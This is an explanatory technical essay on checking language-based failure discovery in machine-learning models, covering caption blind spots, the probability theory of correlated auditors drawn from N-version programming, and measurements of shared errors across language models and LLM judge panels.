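# Checking language-based failure discovery with varied auditors, embedding clusters and human inspection

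## How language-first auditing misses failures, and three proposed checks

A trained model can do well on average and still fail repeatedly on one kind of input. An *error slice* is a group of similar inputs on which a model does clearly worse than its average. People used to find error slices by looking for what a model's mistakes had in common, but in recent years language models have been used for much of this work. In *language-first auditing*, a language model captions the failed inputs or proposes descriptions of inputs that seem likely to cause failures, and software then groups or tests the data by those descriptions. An *auditor* is any model, person or procedure that searches for the systematic failures of another model, the *audited model*.

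Language-first auditing is fast, and an engineer can read its findings. But a failure has to appear as text before the audit can do anything with it. If a kind of failure is hard to describe or never occurs to the auditor, the auditor will systematically miss it. This kind of failure is called a *blind spot*.

### The basic terms, with one example

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) examined a classifier on ImageNet, a public collection of labeled photographs. The classifier recognized 30.0% of the ant photographs, but only 20.9% of those associated with the word "flower", where it tended to mistake the ants for bees.

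Are ants on flowers an error slice? Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the traditional criterion. A group $S$ counts if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(u) \mid u \in S] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(u)] > \tau,$$

where $\ell(u)$ is the error on input $u$ and $\tau$ is a threshold that the auditor picks. With all ant photographs as the reference, the error rate is 79.1% in the flower group and 70.0% overall, a gap of 9.1 percentage points. So the group is an error slice at a threshold of five points and fails to be one at ten.

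A *failure hypothesis* describes in words a group on which the model is thought to underperform, such as "the classifier does badly on ants photographed on flowers." The hypothesis can be wrong, and testing it requires ant-on-flower photographs in general, including those the classifier got right.

*Coherence* is the degree to which the members of a group share one recognizable property. Misclassified ant photos form a coherent group if every ant sits on a flower, but not if some photos show flowers, some are blurry and others are mislabeled. Researchers disagree about how to measure coherence. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) defines a coherent group as one whose predictions are wrong for the same reasons. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) criticize the usual evaluations for needing slice labels prepared in advance,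 when the goal is to find slices that nobody has labeled.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to an input. Inputs that the network treats as similar have embeddings that are close together. CLIP, a network from OpenAI, embeds images and text in the same space, so software can measure how close a photograph is to the word "flower".

A *model family* is a set of models from one developer or built on one base model. The ant example warrants some caution because the audited classifier and the model that scored the keywords describing its mistakes were different versions of CLIP.

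### From captions to keywords

The example uses a method called Bias-to-Text (B2T). It takes the images of one class that the classifier got wrong and captions each with a captioning model, ClipCap by default. A keyword extractor then pulls up to 20 common words or short phrases from the captions. For ants, these included "flower", "tree", "spider" and "black".

Common words need not point to a cause, since "bird" will turn up in captions of any bird photograph. B2T therefore scores each keyword $a$ by

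$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}),$$

where sim is the average cosine similarity (a standard measure of closeness) between the embedding of the word and the embeddings of the images. A high score means that the word lies closer to the failures than to the successes. In a test on waterbirds photographed against land or water, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" about zero. Across the keywords for that class, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of -0.95 between the score and how well the classifier did on the matching images. When the pipeline has the right word, then, the score is informative. It is also cheap: captioning 19,867 portraits took about half an hour on a single graphics card, and everything after that took under a minute.

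Older methods clustered the errors and named the clusters afterwards, which could produce nonsensical names such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", quoted in *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025). Putting the words first helps because a group whose members all carry the same tag is coherent more or less by construction.

The drawback is that the audit can now miss a failure at three points. The caption may omit it, the model that proposes hypotheses may not include it, or the name may describe the group poorly.

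### What captions leave out

An accurate caption can omit the detail an auditor needs. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a cat on a table near a lamp. A caption with only that description is correct but omits the cat's markings, the lamp's ceramic base and how the objects are arranged. If a classifier failed on cats with those markings, a keyword extractor couldn't identify the markings from the caption.

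In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that people who describe pictures leave out whatever seems obvious or beside the point, especially spatial relations, exact counts, absent things, and what happens before or after. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web-scale collection used to train vision-language models, truly express a spatial relation. They found the same tendency in captions written by GPT-4.

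Newer captioners should fix some of this, but a model that counts correctly when asked may still not volunteer a count. In a controlled study, Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under an ordinary instruction, two captions contained a negation and two contained a temporal relation. When the instruction asked for all four kinds of information, 52 contained a negation and 44 a temporal relation. When the instruction required longer captions, people mostly added more of what they already tended to mention. An auditor therefore has to ask for the missing kind of information, which requires knowing what is missing, and that is close to the original problem.

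The problem is worse with unfamiliar images. When Kim and colleagues tried B2T on chest X-rays, ClipCap produced captions such as "broken nose". They concluded that domains like this need a specialized captioner.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines this limit for a method that audits image search. The method captions a collection, has a language model extract entities (objects, descriptors, settings), and compares how often each entity occurs among the top-ranked images for a query and in the collection as a whole. It can detect only entities within the *caption vocabulary*, the set of all words that the captioner uses for those images.

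They also prove something reassuring about biased captioners. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the captioner mentions an entity when it is present, and $\beta$ the probability that it does so when the entity is absent. Then

$$\text{expected observed over-representation} = (\alpha - \beta) \times \text{true over-representation}.$$

The expected gap has the right direction as long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, but it can be too small to detect. For a feature that is over-represented by 40 percentage points, a captioner that mentions it in 60% of the images that have it and 5% of those that do not will show a gap of 22 points. A captioner that mentions it in 2% of the images that have it and never otherwise will show a gap of 0.8 points, well under the five-point minimum that Parent and colleagues mostly use. If the captioner has no word for the feature, both probabilities are zero, so the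 gap is zero however large the true effect is.

Captions can capture properties of a whole image as well as objects. Parent and colleagues turned half of a set of television photographs gray and searched the set for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was gray, and the method correctly reported "black-and-white" as the strongest association. But grayness has an everyday name, unlike a slight difference in noise between two scanners.

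### What the proposer does not think of, or throws away

Some methods skip captions and ask a language model what might go wrong. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) audits models that answer questions about images. For each target, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with it. An object detector ranks the images by how confidently it finds each candidate. The method then compares the audited model's answers on the highest- and lowest-ranked images.

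Before these steps, the candidates pass through filters. One keeps only candidates that have a physical presence and definite pixels in the image, and its prompt gives "sunlight" as an example to reject. Another removes words that most people would not understand without background knowledge, such as "liana", but keeps "vine".

These filters discard some of the proposers' ideas. Before filtering, all three language models that Hosseini and colleagues compared listed "sunlight" as a feature of howler monkey photographs, and two listed "liana". Rejecting sunlight is sensible because an object detector cannot draw a box around it, but a classifier can still depend on it. The SpurLens team aims for precision over completeness and says that filtering probably lowered the largest effects it could measure.

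Other blind spots come from habit. Chen and colleagues observe that earlier language-first methods focused on the main object, such as its color or type, and often overlooked the background and global properties such as noise or lighting. They had the model generate attributes for all three levels, but this helps only with the levels someone has thought to list. Zhang and colleagues combine a language model's prior knowledge with captions of the actual data to catch rare configurations that prior knowledge does not anticipate. However, they keep the captions focused by guiding them with attributes from the language model, so the captions still partly depend on that prior knowledge.

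### When the name fits badly

A pipeline can also find a real failure but label it misleadingly. When Kim and colleagues ran B2T on photographs with artificial frost, one of the leading keywords was "window". A frosted picture does look like a scene behind an icy pane, but an engineer who took the keyword literally would collect pictures of windows and might well find that the model classifies them correctly.

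The classifier recognized 18.1% of the ants associated with "black", fewer than the 20.9% it recognized for "flower". Yet "black" scored 0.10 and "flower" 1.03, so anyone working down the list by score would reach "black" last. Perhaps "black" is about equally close to most ant photographs, in which case the score cannot separate the failures from the rest.

Methods that cluster first and name the clusters afterwards also have this problem. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites a finding that models that underperform on a discovered slice often do not underperform on the whole group covered by the slice's concept.

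### Missed failures and false hypotheses

In the frost example, the auditor *missed* a real failure. If it also reported that the classifier does badly on windows, and the classifier does not, that report is a *false failure hypothesis*. The missed fault stays in place with no sign that it exists. Someone who believes the false hypothesis may spend an afternoon investigating it or retrain the classifier on the wrong data.

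A hypothesis can be false even if its group has a high error rate, because the grouping may be sloppy or a vision-language model may have wrongly detected the described property. Zhang and colleagues therefore score how strongly each input matches the description and keep the hypothesis only if errors rise with the strength of the match. The idea is sound, but their default rule uses the steepest slope found in any stretch of the data, which gives a noisy hypothesis many chances to pass. This kind of verification can only remove hypotheses, not add them.

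Ranking the candidates has a similar effect. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that some discovered slices are noise and that analyzing all of them is often impractical, so it ranks slices higher when their members fail in the same way and sit close together in the embedding. A real failure with scattered members will rank lower.

A check on language-first auditing can therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Pooling the findings of several auditors should reduce missed failures but will usually add false hypotheses. Keeping only the findings the auditors agree on should reduce false hypotheses, but it discards any failure that only one auditor noticed.

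### The three checks

One proposal is to repeat the audit with models from several families, in the hope that they have different blind spots. Kim and colleagues compared five captioning models on B2T and found that all five led to "forest" but only one to "rainforest", and they suggest combining a few. How much this helps depends on error correlation, the tendency of two auditors to be wrong on the same items. Hosseini and colleagues report that about half of the features proposed by Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen had a near-equivalent on GPT-4's list. They take the overlap as a sign that their results do not depend on one model, but it also limits how many of the first family's blind spots a second one can cover.

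Caption-free clustering groups errors by their embeddings, or by other numerical features, before anyone describes them in words. *Domino* (2022) is a well-known method that clusters first and names afterwards. Images of howler monkeys behind lianas could form a cluster even if no captioner knew the word. But the embedding may also miss some distinctions, particularly if the network learned from captions. Kamath and colleagues found that versions of CLIP chose the right spatial description for 26% to 31% of images, where guessing would give 25%. Much of the evidence on caption-free clustering comes from planted failures, which are error slices that researchers create to test whether a method finds them. Further evidence comes from head-to-head comparisons with language-first methods and from cases in medical imaging.

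The remaining check is to show people the *unlabeled failure groups*, clusters with no name yet, and let them work out what the members share. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) treats this as two steps, in which a person forms a failure hypothesis from the group and the researchers then test it. This check doesn't require guessing in advance where the model will fail, but someone has to look at the pictures, and people can see a pattern in a group that has none. Studies with human participants show how often people make this mistake.

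## What probability theory says about adding another auditor

A second auditor helps only by catching failures the first one missed, so its value depends on how often each auditor misses failures and how strongly their misses are correlated.

### Two auditors

Pick a failure at random from all those the audited model has. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second auditors miss it, and let $M_1$ and $M_2$ equal 1 for a miss and 0 for a find. The product $M_1M_2$ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the probability of a joint miss. From the definition of covariance,

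$$\mathbb{E}[M_1M_2] = \mathbb{E}[M_1]\,\mathbb{E}[M_2] + \text{Cov}(M_1, M_2).$$

The covariance is the error correlation $\rho$ multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a variable that equals 1 with probability $p$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. So

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula for *false agreement*, in which two models accept the same false claim. The same algebra applies to two auditors that overlook the same failure.

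The first term is the share of failures that both auditors would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the share added by correlation between their misses. If each auditor misses 20% of failures, both miss 4% at a correlation of zero, 12% at 0.5 and all 20% at 1.

A second auditor whose misses are less correlated with the first's may be no more useful if it also misses more failures. Suppose the first auditor misses 20% of failures, and the candidates for the second are one that misses 20% with a correlation of 0.5 and one that misses 50% with a correlation of 0.1. The joint miss rate with the second candidate is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.5$, or 12%, the same as with the first candidate. The lower correlation exactly offsets the higher miss rate.

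If nobody knows the correlation, the separate miss rates still set limits, known as the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both miss}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2).$$

Two auditors together can't miss a larger share of failures than the better one misses alone. The share they both miss can be as low as zero, unless their miss rates add up to more than 100%. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. Both auditors err together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent and at most 5% of the time if they are not, so the joint error rate can be ten times the independent rate with no change in either auditor's accuracy.

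A correlation can be hard to interpret because $\rho$ cannot reach 1 when two auditors have different miss rates. In this example, with miss rates of 10% and 5%, its maximum is about 0.69, which occurs when the weaker auditor misses everything that the better one misses. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore close to the maximum, and it means a joint miss rate of 4.4% out of a possible 5%.

### Larger panels

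Now suppose there are $k$ auditors, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. If someone averages their verdicts, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one verdict. For independent auditors it would be $\sigma^2/k$. The correlated panel therefore carries as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

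independent auditors. This is the *effective number of votes*. As $k$ grows it approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.4 no panel is worth more than 2.5 votes, and five auditors already provide 1.9. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models and got the number in the title.

The formula applies to averaging and, roughly, to voting. In an audit, it can be enough for one auditor to find a failure, if someone follows up every finding. The audit then misses a failure only when all $k$ auditors miss it. The probability of this depends on how difficulty is spread over the failures, and pairwise correlations don't determine it when there are three or more auditors.

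### Why separate auditors miss the same things

Software engineers encountered this problem in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output is used. They hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why this hope fails even if the teams work independently.

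They define $\theta(x)$ as the proportion of programmers in an imagined population whose programs would fail on input $x$. In auditing, $x$ corresponds to a failure of the audited model, and $\theta(x)$ to the proportion of auditors of some kind that would miss it. A high $\theta$ means that the failure is hard to find.

Draw two auditors at random from this population. For any particular failure, they miss independently, so both miss it with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the failures gives

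$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the independent result. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every failure is equally hard to find.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Both coins are tossed under the same condition, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together with probability $0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.26$, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. The difference arises because the coins share a condition, even though neither affects the other.

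Dividing the joint probability by $\mathbb{E}[\theta]$ gives the chance that the second auditor misses a failure, given that the first one did:

$$P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta] + \frac{\text{Var}(\theta)}{\mathbb{E}[\theta]}.$$

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains the extra term with a pair of emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Likewise, if one auditor misses a failure, that is evidence that the failure is hard to find, so another auditor is more likely to miss it too.

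The effect can be large even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, a single program fails on one input in 5,000, and no input causes more than 10% of the programmers' versions to fail. Majority voting among five versions lowers the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, while a calculation that assumes independence predicts a reduction of more than five. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

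*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two randomly chosen programs both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected if they failed independently. Almost all the failures come from two inputs that most of the programmers handle wrongly.

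Keeping auditors from seeing each other's notes doesn't help much. It can stop one auditor from copying another's mistake, but it doesn't make hard failures easier to find.

### Auditors that use different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalized the model to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$. With one auditor of each kind,

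$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the failures that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the pair then does better than two independent auditors would.

Using a second method can help even when the covariance is positive. Littlewood describes two draws from a single method as the worst case when other things are equal. Since $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative, a mixed pair misses no more than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that two A programs may still beat one of each if B is much less reliable than A, however different the methods are.

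They also doubt that anyone can count on a negative covariance. They cite one experiment where the two difficulty functions were positively correlated and another where the correlation was negative, and they call the negative case "rather a contrived one". They think nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

Two language models from different families differ in their training, which may give them somewhat different difficulty functions. But in a language-first audit, a failure with no ready description is hard for both to find. Caption-free clustering doesn't have that difficulty, so it looks more like a genuinely different method B. It has other difficulties, though, and language models share some of them. For example, a failure with only a handful of examples may produce neither a visible cluster nor a repeated keyword.

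### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known early test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities write the same program, a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared their output with that of a trusted version.

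Of the programs Knight and Leveson tested, six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, against a threshold of 2.33 at their chosen significance level.

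Using programmers from different universities did not prevent this, since all the analyzed shared faults appeared at both universities. Some faults arose because programmers lacked the same knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when numerical precision is limited. Others considered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first failed every time the second did, so the overlap for this fault was at the Fréchet upper bound.

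Algirdas Avizienis, the leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that this test was unfair because the programming process was casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. In their own experiment at UCLA, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process with isolation rules, communication protocols and explicit requirements for diversity.

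Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They mainly argued that independence concerns failures, not faults, because two programs can fail on the same input due to faults that look unrelated. Counting identical faults therefore doesn't test independence, and they found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested it any other way. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms, which leaves little room for diversity. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs that reached the same conclusion as theirs and had one of the critics on its team.

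Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. Stricter isolation wouldn't remove the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, although requiring different methods might reduce the overlap in failures. Diversity can still help when failures aren't independent, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. In their data, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average three-program majority on 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues warn that the trios varied widely around that average, and some did considerably worse than some single programs.

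Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they produced 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. They traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios had no failures.

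A different method is useful only if it changes which cases are hard, and changing the programming language seems to have made little difference. Shape of Code counted 426 joint failures within Pascal and 424 each within Python and Rust.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic. Suppose that language auditors cannot find 10% of a model's failures at all, because the failures are too hard to put into words. Each language auditor misses 20% of the rest, independently of the others. One auditor then misses

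$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.20 = 28\%.$$

Two auditors together miss $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.20^2 = 13.6\%$ of failures, and three miss 10.7%. A fourth would lower the miss rate to 10.1%, and adding more could never bring it below 10%.

Adding a clustering method that misses half of all failures, independently of the two language auditors, reduces the combined miss rate to $0.136 \times 0.5 = 6.8\%$. On its own, the clustering method is much worse than a third language model, missing 50% of failures rather than 28%, but it is the better addition because it can find some failures that the language auditors cannot.

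That result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The clustering method could miss 50% of failures overall but 90% of those that are hard to put into words, for example if its embedding came from a network that learned from captions. The trio would then miss 10.6%, almost the same as three language auditors. If the method instead missed only 20% of the hard failures, with its overall miss rate still at 50%, the trio would miss 3.9%. The difference between 10.6% and 3.9% is entirely due to Littlewood and Miller's covariance, which can't be inferred from the clustering method's overall accuracy.

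The example also shows how the effective number of votes can mislead. Any two of the language auditors have a correlation of 0.29, which limits the effective number of votes to 3.5. If a very large panel were equivalent to 3.5 independent auditors that each miss 28%, pooling its findings would leave about 1.2% of failures undiscovered, but the true figure is 10%. The same correlation could come from mild variation in difficulty across all the failures or, as here, from a few failures that all the language auditors miss.

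### Three ways to combine the findings

So far a failure has counted as found if any auditor finds it. An engineer could instead take a majority vote or require every auditor to agree. Those rules are meant to keep out false failure hypotheses, so suppose the example also includes 100 plausible but false hypotheses, and each auditor accepts each one with probability 10%, independently of the other auditors.

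| Rule | Real failures missed by three language auditors | Real failures missed by two language auditors and clustering | False hypotheses kept, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every finding | 10.7% | 6.8% | 27.1 |
| Majority vote | 19.4% | 28.0% | 2.8 |
| Require agreement | 53.9% | 71.2% | 0.1 |

The first and last rows show the expected trade-off between missed failures and false hypotheses. Replacing the third language auditor with clustering improves the pooled result but, surprisingly, raises the majority vote's miss rate from 19.4% to 28.0%, the same as one language auditor working alone. Clustering finds half of the hard-to-describe failures, which is the only reason to include it, but the two language auditors outvote it every time. On the other failures, it breaks ties between them at random.

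The software models support the same warning. Littlewood and colleagues report that using diverse methods can make a two-out-of-three vote worse than using a single method, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix in such a system. An extra auditor can increase the number of misses under a vote, but never when one success is enough. For a failure that 60% of auditors miss, a majority vote of three misses it 64.8% of the time and a majority vote of five 68.3%. If someone keeps every finding, three auditors miss it 21.6% of the time and five 7.8%. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which seven software versions were best and adding more made the system less reliable.

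Requiring agreement also removes fewer false hypotheses than the last column suggests, because auditors can make the same mistakes. If four of the 100 fool every language auditor, a panel of language auditors that requires agreement will keep all four.

A more basic objection to voting on discoveries is that a majority rule counts an auditor's silence about a failure as a vote against it. An auditor that searches freely usually hasn't considered the failures it doesn't mention. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, by contrast, every program had to answer every input, so each vote was a judgment.

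Pooling the findings and then testing each one on data makes more sense than taking a majority vote. Suppose a test rejects 90% of the false hypotheses but also wrongly rejects 5% of the real failures. Testing the pooled findings of the two language auditors and the clustering method then leaves 2.7 false hypotheses and a miss rate of 11.5%. The majority vote lets through about as many false hypotheses but misses 28.0% of the real failures. However, pooling requires testing every finding, and for an unlabeled failure group, someone first has to work out what to test.

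### What has to come from measurement

Using any of these formulas requires estimates of its inputs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between versions rather than assume it. They doubt that anyone could estimate $\theta(x)$ for new software, because that would require many independently written programs. Such an estimate is more practical for auditing, because running another language model costs far less than hiring another team of programmers. Someone could run fifty auditors on a known failure and count how many miss it.

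Estimating the number of undiscovered failures from the overlap between two auditors' lists can miss failures that neither auditor is able to find. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose the model in the worked example has 1,000 failures, and two language auditors each find 720 of them, with 576 appearing on both lists. The standard estimate of the total is $720 \times 720 / 576 = 900$. The two lists together contain 864 different failures, so the estimate implies that 36 remain undiscovered. The actual number is 136, because the estimate leaves out the 100 failures that no language auditor can find.

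Gorbett and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that infer error rates from agreement between models. These methods usually assume that errors are independent given the correct answer, and shared errors violate that assumption. To measure a shared blind spot, a researcher needs a list of failures that did not come from the auditors under test. Planted failures provide one, although they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Questions with known answers provide another and are much easier to collect, but answering a question is a different task from thinking of it.

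## How often models from different families make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured error correlation mostly by giving many language models the same questions with known answers. Models from different developers share far more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent, and pairing models from different families removes only a small part of the overlap.

### Identical wrong answers

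*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025; a different team from Bias-to-Text's) takes most of its data from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied answers from 349 open models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM supplied answers from 71 models, many of them proprietary, to 14,042 questions with four options.

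Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong option. The average was 42.3% on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM, compared with 12.7% and 33.3% for models that picked wrong options at random.

Random picking is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that on a four-option question 70% of wrong answers go to one option and 15% to each of the other two. Two models that err independently would then match in 53.5% of the cases where both are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how close each wrong answer is to correct. The reason for a match matters little in an audit, because two auditors that give the same wrong answer can't correct each other.

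A regression over all pairs of models shows which ones agree most on their errors. The coefficients below are in percentage points, and the accuracy rows give the effect of one standard deviation.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for two unrelated models of average accuracy | 39.8 | 60.2 |
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| First model more accurate | +1.4 | +5.5 |
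| Second model more accurate | +1.3 | +5.4 |
| Extra when both are more accurate | +2.3 | +2.6 |

On HELM, two average models from the same developer should agree on about 62% of their joint errors. Two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation better than average should agree on about 74%, so being strong aligns their mistakes more than sharing a developer does. On Hugging Face the order is reversed, with expected agreement of 54% for two average models with the same developer and architecture and 45% for two stronger models that share neither. Architecture probably matters so much there because many of the models are modified versions of someone else's base model.

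Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring in a way that resembles an audit where one success is enough. Up to twenty firms each used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. An applicant got no interviews only if every firm ranked them below the top quarter. With twenty independent rankings, that would happen to 0.3% of applicants, but in the simulation it happened to around 20%. Some of them may have been a poor fit for the job, so the excess may not all be error.

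### Stronger models, more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a more careful measure of similarity. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for accuracy, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options instead of only its top choice. It is

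$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. The other term, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the agreement expected from independent models that are equally good. If the models put average probabilities $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ on the correct option, and every question has $m$ options, then

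$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}.$$

For two models that each assign 70% probability to the correct one of four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52$. If they actually agree 76% of the time, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, $\kappa_p$ is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend, though they call this analysis preliminary. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Using an unusual architecture, Mamba, didn't seem to reduce the similarity much.

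Similarity between an auditor and the model it audits can also bias the auditor's judgments. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without a reference answer. After controlling for accuracy, they still found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. For example, one of Alibaba's larger Qwen models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a large Llama model from Meta. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Using an auditor from another developer doesn't prevent this bias if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the audited model.

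### Nine judges, then thirty-two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how this overlap affects a panel. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average error correlation between two judges was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair.

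Family made little difference. Pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Some pairs were much less correlated, such as Gemini and one of the Llama models at 0.16, but family alone wouldn't have identified them.

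Some of these "errors" are on pairs whose correct label is disputed. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the set on which people disagreed most, and 22 had no label that at least half the annotators supported. Only five came from the third on which people mostly agreed. That is still more than would be expected if the judges made errors independently, but it is 0.5% of the set, compared with 5.1% for all 51 pairs.

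For comparison, Kohli also gives an effective number of votes for humans, 5.79. It comes from a simulation that drew ten labels for each pair from the pool of a hundred, treating annotators as interchangeable. Real annotators have habits, such as reading "contradicts" too broadly, and those who share a habit would tend to make the same mistakes. The simulation doesn't capture these shared habits, so 5.79 probably overstates how independent ten actual people would be.

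In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement with 32 judges on 1,000 items from each of the same three sets. The effective number of votes was 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00, so more than tripling the panel did not raise it.

They also asked how many randomly chosen people would estimate the spread of human opinion as accurately as the 32 models do. The answer was 2.3 to 3.8, depending on the set. Matching the variety of the models' errors instead took 4.2 to 6.5 people. The two figures differ because models can err in many different directions while their average stays far from the human one. Li and colleagues project that even an unlimited number of similar judges would estimate opinion no more accurately than four people.

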